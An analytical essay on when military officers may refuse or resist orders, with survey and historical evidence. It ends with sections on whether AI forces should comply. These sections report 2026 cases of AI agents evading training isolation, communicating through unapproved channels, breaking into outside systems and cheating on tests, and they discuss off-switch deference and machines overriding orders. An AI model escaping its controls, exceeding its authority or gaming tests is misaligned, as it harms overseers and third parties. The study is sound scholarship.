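Feaver describes civilians who worry that their military agent will not do what they ask. Maurer considers the reverse case, in which a general worries that obeying will make him an accomplice because the elected principal is attacking the public's liberties. In this inverted version of the civil-military problematique, the military presumes to save democracy rather than threatening it, which makes Maurer uneasy. He notes that neither the Constitution nor any statute makes the armed forces the protector of civil liberties against the president, and that whatever a general does will look like a betrayal of either the president or the Constitution.

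He proposes a statutory safe harbour that would protect the most senior officers from punishment if they meet certain conditions. He takes the first two conditions from Dehn, who tried in *The Good Officer* (2022) to balance General Milley's oath against his duty to obey.

1. The officer must reasonably believe, "to a moral certainty", that carrying out the order would clearly violate the Constitution or a federal law, or would clearly violate or seriously impair constitutional principles of the highest order. He must know enough of the facts and the law to judge this.
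2. He may take only those measures that he reasonably believes to be less serious, constitutionally, than the order itself. They must be necessary to prevent it, and likely to prevent it at least for long enough to let others intervene.
3. He must advise the civilian first. If the civilian will not change course, or will not hear him, the officer must promptly report the order to Congress, for example to the chairs and ranking members of the armed services committees.
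4. If he resigns in good faith on constitutional grounds, he keeps his retirement benefits, and nobody may treat the resignation as a dereliction of duty.
5. He gains no power to arrest or remove any civilian.

Maurer would also write positive duties into the statute. A general who received an order whose constitutionality was unclear would have to ask for its legal justification. As in his fiduciary model, the general would owe loyalty to the office rather than to the person who holds it. Courts-martial could still punish officers who acted in bad faith or recklessly.

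Maurer permits defiance in far fewer cases than Snider permits dissent, but he also permits more drastic action. Dehn's test covers officials who "resist, obstruct, or disobey", so it includes resistance as well as refusal. Dehn rules out a coup because it would do more damage than it prevented. The bar on arresting civilians matters because many actions fall between declining an order and staging a coup. In August 2020 two retired officers, John Nagl and Paul Yingling, published an open letter urging Milley to have President Trump physically removed from the White House if he lost the election and refused to leave. Maurer calls this advice dangerous, and his statute would forbid it.

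The scheme is weakest on lawful orders, where officers need it most. They could refuse an order that clearly violates the Constitution without the scheme, because such an order is unlawful. Only the wording about impairing "constitutional principles of the highest order" covers lawful orders, and Maurer admits that Dehn gives no test for identifying such principles or for choosing between them when they conflict. For example, when a president sends troops against protesters, there is a good case for counting both free assembly and civilian control of the military among them.

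The report to Congress is more promising. Dehn doubts that Congress can check a president in time, or that it will be willing to try. But a ranking member is the committee's senior member from the minority party, so someone with a motive to act would hear about the order even if the president's allies ignored it. The report also stops an officer from obstructing the president in secret.

### Objection without refusal

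Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, allows no refusal of lawful orders, but he worries about what he calls constitutional corrosion, in which leaders use lawful powers to disable an institution that is supposed to check them, or to turn loyalty to an office into loyalty to a person or party. A series of loyalty tests disguised as routine personnel decisions might count as corrosion even if each decision is legal, but a president winning an argument with Congress does not.

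An individual officer is poorly placed to recognise corrosion because he usually sees only one piece of it. Shulkitas therefore asks for "deliberative friction", in which the officer submits a signed, written statement of his constitutional concern to his commander and sends a copy to an inspector general, who investigates complaints inside the armed forces. The commander decides what to do, and the officer carries out the decision. The statement stays on file so that someone who later collects many of them can see whether they form a pattern.

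Shulkitas argues that a force quick to refuse orders is no safer than one that obeys every order and so would carry out a bad one. He cites a 2021 warning by Risa Brooks, Golby and Heidi Urben about officers who are "increasingly willing to pick and choose" among lawful orders. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, likewise leave it to elected officials, constitutional institutions and the American people to check contentious policies.

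The main attraction of deliberative friction is that mistakes do little harm. An officer who wrongly objects in writing takes up a few hours of a few people's time, whereas one who wrongly refuses may wreck a lawful policy that voters chose. Officers can therefore safely object much more often than they could refuse.

The weakness of a memo is that the order still goes ahead. This is tolerable when civilians can reverse the harm later, but they can't reverse deaths. The inspector general may not help much either. STL.News' *Army IG Overhaul Restores Command Authority* (2026) describes an Army directive from March 2026 that gives an inspector general seven working days to assess whether a complaint of misconduct is credible. If he refers it to the command, he cannot direct what the command does with it. An officer who concedes that an order is lawful may not be alleging misconduct, and a complaint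 about one isolated part of a pattern could easily look like speculation, which the Army doesn't count as credible.

A signed objection also identifies its author. Federal law protects officers who communicate lawfully with Congress or an inspector general, but a commander can damage an officer's career in ways that are hard to prove. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026), in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, argue that leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation. Without that assurance, the officers with the most to lose will not write memos, and their silence will look like agreement.

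### Troops in American cities

President Trump never invoked the Insurrection Act in 2020, so the generals never had to choose whether to obey. All of these writers, and Feaver too, would have told them to argue against invoking it while he was still deciding.

One of Milley's actions is harder to classify. On 2 June 2020, he sent a memo to all the services reminding troops of their oath to the Constitution (Common Dreams 2020). WisBlawg's *Joshua Braver Examines When Military Officers Should Disobey Orders* (2026) traces Braver's research to that summer. On the podcast WI Law in Action (2026), Braver took Milley's appeal to the oath to imply that an order could be lawful but unconstitutional, which he called "a paradox or maybe just nonsense" to a lawyer. The memo's audience seems more important than its logic, because an objection to the president helps him decide, while a reminder to the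 troops may affect whether they carry out his decision. Milley did not tell anyone to disobey, but a president could reasonably have wondered why he sent the memo that week.

If the president had ordered the deployment, Milburn would have told the generals to weigh the benefit of restoring order against the likely harm, including damage to public trust in the military. Unless the benefit was clearly greater, they would have had to refuse openly and accept dismissal. Snider would have let a general resign who thought the deployment would betray the profession's trust with the public. Burk, as Golby reads him, would have wanted the general to argue against the deployment as well as he could and then send the troops.

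Under Maurer's proposed statute, a general would have asked for the legal justification, advised against the deployment and reported it to the committee leaders if the president insisted. He could then have defied the order only if he was morally certain that it was unconstitutional or seriously impaired the highest constitutional principles. It is hard to be that certain about a deployment that might only involve guarding a courthouse. Shulkitas would have had him send a signed memo to his superior and the inspector general, and then deploy the troops.

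Obeying the deployment order under written protest seems the best of these answers, because civilians can recall the troops the next day and a court may have time to rule. Soldiers would have a duty to refuse a later order to fire on a peaceful crowd, since it would be manifestly unlawful. But a general who refuses to deploy because such an order might follow is punishing the president for an order he hasn't given.

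A serious counterargument is that a general has lawyers and perhaps several days to think, while a private with a rifle, once the general sends the troops, may have to make the hardest decision in a few seconds without a lawyer. A general who obeys therefore owes it to the private to insist, before anyone deploys, on written rules about when soldiers may use force. He should also tell the president which orders the soldiers will be bound to refuse.

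### Open objection and quiet delay

Milburn allows officers wide room to refuse orders, but he condemns those who pretend to obey. A third of the officers in his survey favoured indirect methods such as leaking to journalists or "slow rolling" (deliberate delay). One Army colonel said slow rolling was the form of disobedience he had seen most often. Another officer said acting covertly was his only way to reduce the risk of American casualties.

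Milburn answers that the officer may be wrong. If the officer objects openly, the civilian can reconsider, find someone else to do the job, or insist and punish him for refusing. If the officer says yes and then stalls, the civilian can't make any of these choices because he doesn't know the officer objects.

Delay also spoils the evidence on which civilians judge their policies. Suppose a president thinks that a new policy has an even chance of being sound. If the military carries it out properly, a sound policy succeeds 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. When a policy fails, the chance that it was sound drops to

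$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8} = 20\%$$

and the president has good reason to abandon it. Now suppose that his generals stall, so that even a sound policy succeeds only 20% of the time. Failure then tells him nothing, and the chance that the policy was sound is still 50%. But he doesn't know about the stalling, so he will still conclude that it is 20%, and he may drop a good policy because the people who disliked it made it fail.

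Writing before civilians repealed the ban on openly gay people serving in the military, Milburn imagined one service chief stalling the change while the others carried it out wholeheartedly and showed that it worked. The chief might have been just as sincere as an officer stalling an immoral order, and nobody could have corrected him until the other services had proved him wrong.

Refusing openly is not enough to preserve civilian choice, though. If all the generals who could command an operation refuse together, the president knows what has happened but still can't act. The same is true if a commander announces his refusal an hour before the operation, when nobody has time to replace him. An officer who wants to leave the decision with civilians has to object early and help his successor take over.

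A planned broadcast in 2026 shows open objection working more or less as it should. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would livestream the execution of Nidal Hasan, a former Army psychiatrist who murdered 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. The Daily Beast's *Military Chiefs Revolt Over Pentagon Pete's 'Barbaric' Execution Plan* reported that at least 60 service members had asked for exemptions from taking part in the execution, and that 72 retired senior officers had signed a letter against the broadcast. The requests gave the Pentagon advance notice that it would need other people, and it could presumably have found them.

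Trump dropped the livestream after the outcry, according to *The Stack of U.S. Military Affairs*, and a federal judge later paused the execution so that a court could hear Hasan's claims. Republican lawmakers had also objected to the broadcast, so the service members were not solely responsible for stopping it. If a camera crew had instead faked a technical fault on the day, the broadcast would also have been stopped, but Trump would have had no objection to consider or overrule.

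## How often soldiers refuse, and what the public wants of them

The service members who asked to be excused from Hasan's execution had time to think, and nobody was pointing a weapon at them. Soldiers who receive an unlawful order in the field may have neither advantage. Human refusal works as a check on such orders only if enough soldiers refuse anyway and their refusal changes what happens. The evidence on this is patchy and comes mostly from a few well-documented atrocities and uprisings, and from surveys in which soldiers predict their own behaviour.

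### My Lai

The Army's inquiry into My Lai, led by Lieutenant General William Peers, concluded that one company killed at least 175 to 200 villagers on 16 March 1968 and met no resistance. According to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, investigators could confirm only three or four of the dead as Viet Cong. A second company may have killed as many as 90 more people nearby, though investigators believed that only ten of its men took part directly.

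The inquiry also found that "many men" in both companies had committed no crime. A man who took no part may have refused, hung back or been somewhere else, so this finding doesn't show how many refused. Reformed Journal claims that Lieutenant Calley ordered about 100 soldiers to shoot villagers in a ditch and that only seven disobeyed. It gives no source, and the figure of 100 is hard to believe because Calley led a single platoon of a few dozen men.

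Digital History recounts that at least one soldier clearly refused. Robert Maples would not fire his machine gun into a ditch full of people, even when his commanding officer aimed a weapon at him. But other soldiers were willing to shoot. One man who took part said, "A lot of people were doing it and I just followed."

None of the men who kept out of the killing reported it. The commander of Calley's company told his men not to discuss it, and advised one of them not to write to his congressman. Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot, saved some villagers, but he was from a different unit, and he called in gunships and ordered his gunner to fire on any American who interfered. He reported the killing the same day. His complaint reached the division's commander in a weakened form, and the brigade commander who had to look into it made what the Peers inquiry called "little more than a pretense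 of an investigation".

Orders from above may have stopped more of the killing than refusals did. Witnesses told the inquiry that orders to stop went out two or three times that morning. One platoon received such an order at about 9.20 and promptly complied. Calley's platoon continued killing until perhaps 10.30, when the order came again.

### Troops facing crowds at home

Soldiers sent against their own countrymen have occasionally refused in large enough numbers to bring down a government. In Petrograd on 26 February 1917, by the calendar then in use, troops obeyed orders to fire on demonstrators and killed dozens. A training detachment of the Volynsky Guards Regiment was among those who fired. That night its sergeants agreed not to shoot at crowds again, and in the morning the men refused to march out and killed their commander. Other regiments joined them within hours, and the tsar abdicated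 a few days later.

The Volynsky soldiers had already obeyed once. They seem to have mutinied because they had seen the result and expected the same order the next day. Mutiny was safer for the regiments that followed, because the authorities could no longer punish everyone. The mutiny involved resistance as well as refusal almost from the start.

In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing to impose martial law on protesters. The army replaced him, and a court-martial later sent him to prison. Crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter the city, and many soldiers talked with them and withdrew. The leadership then kept its troops away from the protesters for about two weeks, drilled them in the official view of the protests and sent them back with live ammunition. On the night of 3 June the troops, including Xu's old army, shot their way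 towards Tiananmen Square.

Nobody ordered East German security forces to fire on the roughly 70,000 people who marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, so the forces were not refusing an order when they held their fire. Local party officials could not get clear instructions from Berlin, saw that the crowd was far larger than they had expected, and pulled their forces back. They may also have doubted that the men would obey an order to shoot. If so, the prospect of refusal helped restrain the officials.

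Three famous cases are too few to show how often soldiers refuse, and historians are more likely to remember refusals that changed a government than ones that changed nothing. But the cases do suggest that Xu failed because his superiors could find another general, whereas the Volynsky sergeants succeeded because the tsar's commanders could not replace the garrison.

### What American troops say they would do

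The best recent survey of soldiers on unlawful orders comes from the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which polled 818 active-duty American service members between 13 and 30 June 2025. *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (The Conversation, 2025) gives the preliminary results. Only 9% said they would "obey any order", while 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment.

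UMass Amherst (2025) put the share who understood their duty to disobey unlawful orders at 80%, the share left after subtracting those three groups. Asked to describe such an order in their own words, 26% of the sample mentioned harming civilians, and about 25% described orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional.

Far fewer, between a third and a half depending on the order, said they would disobey if told to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. So a good part of the sample accepted the duty in general but would not act on it in a clear-cut case. In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, the lab's director, Charli Carpenter, said it was "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey.

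The answers also depended on what the troops had just been thinking about. Among those who met the question about bombing a city first, 69% said they would obey. Among those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey, the figure was 56%. If the lab divided its sample into two equal groups at random, the standard error of that difference (a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it) is

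$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{409} + \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{409}} \approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 percentage points. A gap of 13 points is nearly four times as large, so it is unlikely to be luck. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law also raised their willingness to disobey, by 8 points.

This is encouraging for anyone who trains soldiers, because a few minutes' thought appears to matter. But it gives less reason to rely on refusal as a check, since an intention that shifts so easily in a questionnaire could shift the other way when an officer is shouting. The published account doesn't include details of how the lab recruited its respondents, so the percentages may not hold for the whole force.

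Some respondents said they would confront their superiors. Others imagined creating a diversion, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill". Like slow rolling, these evasions hide the soldier's objection from his superiors.

### When a few refusals are enough

Suppose that a third of soldiers would refuse a criminal order, that each decides independently, and that five soldiers are involved. If the order needs all five to cooperate, at least one refuses and stops it with probability

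$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%$$

If any one of the five can carry it out alone, all of them have to refuse, and the probability is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.4\%$$

The same soldiers can be an excellent check when an operation needs all of them, and almost useless when others can do the job of those who refuse. The shooting at the ditch was more like the second case, because other men still had rifles after Maples refused. An operation that needs a pilot, a weapons crew and an intelligence officer, all hard to replace, is closer to the first.

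Soldiers influence each other's decisions to refuse. The criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose research The Conversation describes, studied actual cases and found that when some troops disobey, even indirectly, others find the courage to do so more easily. That helps explain how quickly the Petrograd mutiny spread. Presumably soldiers also find it easier to shoot after one of them has done so. A unit may therefore refuse almost as a whole or hardly at all, and an average of one third would hide this.

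### Intentions and conduct since 2025

Two American campaigns in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison of what troops say with what they do. The New Republic's *Conscientious Objectors Trying to Flee Military Skyrocket Under Trump* reported that the Center on Conscience and War, which helps service members apply to leave as conscientious objectors, had assisted about 140 applicants since the war with Iran began in February 2026, compared with about 50 in a normal year. Mann-Shafir says in *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis of Conscience* that most of those who contacted the group cited the bombing of an elementary school in Minab on 28 February.

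This is a sharp rise from a tiny base. The American armed forces have about two million members, counting reserves, so 140 applicants are about seven in 100,000. The comparison with the survey is unfair because other objectors may have applied without this group's help, and because most service members never received an order they thought criminal. But applying to leave is easier than refusing an order under fire, and it usually leaves the order for someone else to carry out.

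Officers close to the disputed decisions seem to have been especially cautious. Some service members called a hotline about the boat strikes, but the Orders Project, which offers troops legal advice, had received no calls from officers involved in the strikes, according to The New Republic's *Military Officials Freaked Out After Trump’s First Boat Strike*.

On this evidence, refusal is a real check on orders that need many people who are hard to replace, but it can't be relied on to stop a commander who needs only a few willing soldiers. Even in the first case, surveys probably overstate how many soldiers would refuse, because respondents risk nothing by saying they would.

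### Officers and voters on troops in the streets

Officers and the public disagree about using soldiers at home. In 2022 researchers described two imagined crises to about 800 registered American voters and 137 mid-career officers studying at the US Naval War College. In one, a crowd surrounds Wisconsin's capitol after the 2028 presidential election to stop officials from certifying the result. In the other, a protest over a statue turns into a week of rioting in Pittsburgh. The researchers randomly varied whether the protesters were Democrats or Republicans, then asked whether the president should send soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division with the governor's permission.

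| Response to the unrest (both crises combined) | Voters in favour | Officers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Send the Army | 67% | 23% |
| Give police military-style weapons | 53% | 64% |
| Encourage armed volunteers | 37% | 6% |

The protesters' party made little difference to voters. In the Wisconsin case, 64% would send the Army against the other party's supporters and 60% against their own. In Pittsburgh both figures were 73%. Party made no significant difference to officers either.

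The officers objected to the use of soldiers rather than to force itself, since they were more willing than the public to arm the police heavily. Among officers with more than 20 years' service, 13% favoured sending troops to Wisconsin, compared with 28% of those who had served less time. Veterans among the voters were no more reluctant than other civilians. The researchers inferred that the reluctance comes from professional commitments built up over a career, though officers who rejected the norm against using troops this way may also have left or missed promotion.

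The survey asked whether officers *agreed* with a deployment, so this result isn't evidence that they would refuse one. An officer can strongly oppose a deployment and still carry it out, as the right to be wrong requires. Both deployments were also probably lawful. Several officers wrote to the researchers to insist that the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law restricting military policing, forbids all such deployments, but it doesn't. An officer who refused for that reason would be making the kind of honest mistake that American military law punishes.

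The officers were also a small, self-selected group, and about a fifth of those invited answered. That matters little for a gap of 44 points, but it makes the comparison between senior and junior officers less certain.

### What the public thinks of civilian control

In June 2019 the political scientists Krebs, Ralston and Rapport surveyed 1,921 Americans, with quotas to match the population on age, sex, race, education and region. They asked what a president should do when he and his senior officers disagree about a proposed military mission. Nearly 40% of respondents thought he should approve a mission the officers favour even if he thinks it isn't worthwhile. Just over half thought he should reject a mission they object to even if he thinks it is worthwhile.

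They concluded that Americans don't accept the basic principle of civilian control. Their questions don't quite support that conclusion. A respondent who wants the president to follow his generals' advice may also believe that they must obey him if he rejects it, and a president who always defers to his generals is still exercising his right to decide.

A different survey question measures support for civilian control more directly. Krebs and Ralston reported in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that 53% of Americans in 1998–99 agreed that civilian rather than military officials should have the final say on using force, but only 43% did in 2021.

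Views on who should decide change with the party in power. In 2019, when Donald Trump was president, 58% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans, including those who leaned towards each party, thought the president should give way when officers object. This reversed the usual pattern, since Republicans trusted the military more. The researchers also repeated a question from 2013, when Barack Obama was president. The share who said a wartime president should basically follow the generals' advice changed as follows.

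| | 2013 (Obama) | 2019 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 34% | 11% |
| Democrats | 9% | 28% |

Many people in both parties seem to support whichever authority they expect to agree with them. Democrats may have turned to the generals on principle, because they saw Trump as a unique danger to democracy, but that wouldn't explain why Republicans moved the other way. Krebs and his colleagues predicted that both parties would switch again under President Biden. Democrats did become much less deferential to the generals in 2021, but Republicans became only slightly more deferential. Krebs and Ralston put the small Republican shift down to repeated attacks on military leaders by right-wing politicians and commentators, which had left Republicans doubting that the generals were on their side.

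### Why a majority cannot settle the norm

These surveys are awkward for Feaver and Kohn, who call the electorate the ultimate principal. If voters would rather have generals decide, it seems odd to overrule them in the name of accountability to voters.

The majority is fragile. Democrats and people who lean Democratic made up 56% of the 2019 sample. If the two parties had been equal in number, the share who wanted the president to give way to objecting officers would have been about 49%, the average of 58.0% for Democrats and 40.3% for Republicans. A rule that followed such majorities could shift the final decision on war from presidents to generals and back as the parties alternated in power.

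Voters can also give the generals more influence without abandoning civilian control, by electing a president who promises to follow military advice and removing him if the advice turns out badly. A general who cited a poll as his authority would also be committing himself to other public opinions he might not like. The same public would send the Army against protesters, which most of the surveyed officers opposed.

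So the surveys weaken one premise of the argument from accountability, though they don't refute the argument. The premise is that voters will judge a president by how his decisions turn out. If voters blame him simply for overruling the generals, he has a reason to defer to the generals even when he thinks they are wrong, and to point to their advice when the war goes badly. Voters can then punish him only for a judgement that wasn't really his.

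Public opinion also affects whether civilians can enforce the norm, because a president risks more politically by disciplining a popular general if half the country thinks the general should have had the final say. Officers have supported the norm more than civilians have. In the 1998–99 survey, 44% of civilians wanted the military to have the final say on using force, but only 8% of officers did.

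## The case for AI forces that comply

Officers learn over a career to accept that civilians have the final say. An AI force is a military unit in which AI systems carry out orders with few or no people between the commander and the use of force. It has no career in which to learn to accept civilian authority, so its designers must decide in advance how it will respond to an order that looks illegal. They could build it to carry out orders and leave legal judgement to people.

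Under a sensible version of this proposal, the system could still tell a commander that his target looks like a hospital, ask him to confirm the order and record his answer. Feaver would count all this as advice, and so as working rather than shirking. But once someone with authority has confirmed the order, the system carries it out.

### Whose veto it would be

A machine's refusal ultimately comes from its training. If a company's staff choose the examples and rules that teach a model which orders to reject, they decide what the armed forces can do with it. Voters didn't choose those people and can't remove them. The accountability argument for the civilian right to be wrong therefore applies more strongly to them than to generals, because a president can dismiss a general.

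A president can replace a general who refuses an order. But if the same model controls every drone in a fleet and one drone refuses an order, they all will, and the president is left as if all the generals had refused together.

The American government seems to share this worry. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command. The Pentagon also requires suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models, for a similar reason.

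An article in War on the Rocks grants that leaving core policy decisions to private firms is a problem, but argues that the Pentagon's own checks on AI systems are too weak to support its claim to sole authority over their use. This is a serious difficulty for the case for compliance, because a department needs to be able to verify what a supplier has delivered before it can verify that the system will obey.

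Training also affects how a machine complies. An order to "secure the crossroads" can be carried out in many ways, and the developers' choices will help determine whether the machine sets up a roadblock or shells the nearest houses. Building a machine that never refuses therefore reduces its developers' influence but doesn't end it. The argument does show that private firms shouldn't write the rules of refusal on their own authority, but an elected legislature could write them.

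### Who answers for a legal judgement

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, holds that the duty to comply with that law falls on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon itself. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must themselves determine whether it is lawful. They remain accountable for that determination and can't delegate it to a machine. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) had already said that people can't transfer responsibility for the use of force to algorithms.

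Machines may struggle to comply with the law of war partly because it requires value judgements. Civilians can lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it afterwards, and fighters gain protection when they surrender. The ICRC doubts that a pre-programmed description of a target can keep up with such changes. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, adds that legal rules vary greatly in how abstract they are. A computer command specifies exactly what to do and when, whereas a rule against unnecessary harm applies to countless situations that nobody has listed. Soldiers who break the law of war usually understand what it requires, but Schieman thought machines generally did not yet. He treated this as a question for experiment, and language models have improved a great deal since he wrote.

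In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler bases his argument more on command responsibility than on what machines can do. A navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another is still responsible, because command includes responsibility for what happens in her absence. Filler thinks the same holds for a commander who delegates a task to an AI system. He worries that leaders will use the system as a "moral car wash", treating a killing as something the software authorised instead of something they chose.

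Supporters of compliant systems have a good argument against machines that check legality. If a system sometimes refuses unlawful orders, a commander may assume that any order it accepts is lawful and stop asking whether it is. He has no such excuse when everyone knows the system will fire at whatever he tells it to.

But the ICRC's position doesn't support building obedient machines. The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects people can't sufficiently predict, and strictly limit the rest. Its argument is also stronger against machines that approve attacks than against machines that decline them. A safety catch that prevents a rifle from firing doesn't replace anyone's legal judgement, and the soldier is still responsible for every shot he fires.

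### How an enemy could exploit refusals

If an army's drones won't fire on a vehicle that carries a medical emblem, the enemy will soon learn to paint the emblem on its ammunition trucks. Human soldiers face the same trick, but they differ from one another, whereas copies of one model do not. If the trick has a 20% chance of fooling each of 100 human crews, independently, about 20 crews stop and 80 fight on. If it has a 20% chance of fooling the model, there is a 20% chance that all 100 machines stop. The average number that stop is the same in both cases, but an army could lose a war on a day when all its machines stop.

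The ICRC warns that hacking, spoofing and deceptive countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), written to persuade Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, also says that adversaries can manipulate current AI in ways they could not manipulate older, rule-based systems.

Both focus mainly on the risk that machines will attack the wrong thing. It is reasonable to infer that an enemy could trigger refusals too, but machines that always comply have the same weakness. An enemy who can forge an order, or make a school bus look like a tank, could direct a fully compliant force at the wrong target. Which error is worse depends on the situation. When missiles are approaching a ship, wrongly refusing to fire may kill everyone on board, while in a crowded city a mistaken attack is probably worse.

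### Agents that exceeded their authority

A machine that can disobey orders for good reasons might also disobey them for bad ones. Until recently the evidence for this came mostly from thought experiments and laboratory tests, but in 2026 several AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) ignored the limits of their authority on a large scale.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, between May and July, the company's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them during training and internal cybersecurity tests. The agents communicated through unapproved channels, reached the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed them to do this; they were trying to pass a test, and some looked for ways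 to cheat.

At OpenAI's invitation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, even though their reasoning showed that they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks. In one case that OpenAI published, an agent wrote in its reasoning that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then returned to the goal.

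So an AI system can identify a limit correctly and still cross it. This matters for refusal because a machine trained to weigh its orders against its own view of what is right would need to put the right considerations first reliably. The agents could also be influenced by one another. One had paused because its action might harm an outside company when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents that trust each other's goals could be manipulated. An enemy who gained access to such a channel could presumably try the same thing.

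The incident is weaker evidence against refusal than it first appears. These were research models running with reduced safeguards, and none was refusing an unlawful order. In Feaver's terms, they shirked by pursuing the assigned goal with methods their principal had not allowed. OpenAI also thinks part of the trouble was that its agents rarely gave up. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that stopped and reported that it couldn't do the task would have caused no harm.

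*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that at least one agent judged another agent's activity malicious and declined to take part. Supporters of compliant AI can cite this agent as an example of compliance, since it turned down a request from its peers and kept to the task that people had given it. The incident is therefore a strong reason not to build machines that *act* against their instructions, but a much weaker reason not to build machines that refuse without resisting, by stopping and telling someone.

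### Why an uncertain machine should defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the formal case for deference. In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

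If the person always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, because she permits good plans and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its plan is good, so its uncertainty gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone.

Here is a simple version with numbers. An action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the machine acts on its own estimate, it expects

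$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

Now suppose it defers to a person who makes the wrong choice at a rate $e$, whichever kind of action it is. She permits a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$. Stopping the machine is worth zero, so deferring yields

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e$$

With a perfect judge this is 6. It falls to 2 when $e$ reaches 0.4, so deference is better as long as the person errs less than 40% of the time. Most commanders with a lawyer beside them could probably manage that.

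The margin shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If it assigns probability $p$ to an action being good, where $p$ is at least 0.5, the same calculation shows that deferring is better only while the person's error rate $e$ is below $1-p$, the machine's own chance of being wrong if it went ahead. A machine that is 95% sure will therefore stop deferring to anyone who errs more than 5% of the time.

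That is dangerous if the machine is overconfident. Suppose the true probability is still 0.6 but the machine believes it is 0.95, and the person errs 10% of the time. The machine goes ahead, which is worth 2, when deferring would have been worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also accept that some people shouldn't have the switch at all, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

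The original calculations for the off-switch game assumed particular patterns of belief and human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended them to any pattern and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person wants. The first result counts against compliance. A robot with a correct model of the person can always do better than a blindly obedient one, unless the person is perfectly rational, because it can correct her mistakes.

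Their second result explains why they still favour obedience for now. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of what the person cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than if it had followed every order. A military machine might have a detailed model of enemy supply lines but no model of diplomacy. If a president ordered it to leave a bridge standing because peace talks depended on it, the machine would classify the order as a mistake and destroy the bridge.

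Extra, irrelevant features did less harm, since they made the robot more obedient and it still outperformed one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues proposed a test for missing features, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model can explain each individual order. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. This case for compliance is provisional and weakens as the machines' models improve.

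### Authority and error rates

The off-switch game and the right to be wrong both support deferring to people, but for different reasons. In the game, if the person in the example errs half the time, deferring is worth only 1, so the machine should act on its own estimate. Under Feaver's norm it should still defer, because civilians' authority comes from the voters and doesn't depend on how often they are right.

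The robot in the game is more like Huntington's officer, who obeys because he presumes the statesman is wiser. A designer who relied on the game alone would build a machine that overrules any government it considers sufficiently incompetent.

The machine would also need a way to measure $e$. To know that a president's decisions about war are wrong half the time, it would have to make the value judgements that belong to voters and their representatives. So for lawful orders that seem unwise, the compliance camp should rely on the argument from authority and use the game as additional support.

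Neither argument applies to a commander who knowingly orders a crime. Feaver and Kohn limit the right to be wrong to lawful orders. In the game, a good action is one that serves the person's own preferences, so a commander who wants his prisoners dead isn't making a mistake when he tells the machine to go ahead. Asking him to confirm the order doesn't protect the prisoners, because he will confirm it.

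### When the order is a crime

The main reply to all these arguments is that a fully compliant force would carry out criminal orders as readily as lawful ones. If ordered to shoot prisoners, the whole force would obey, whereas some of the soldiers at My Lai did not take part in the killing.

Supporters of compliant AI forces accept that such forces would carry out unlawful orders, and propose to control the people who give them. Human review should catch most unlawful orders before they are carried out, and the threat of prosecution should deter commanders from giving them. Courts can stop a continuing abuse. Human soldiers have never been a reliable check on unlawful orders either.

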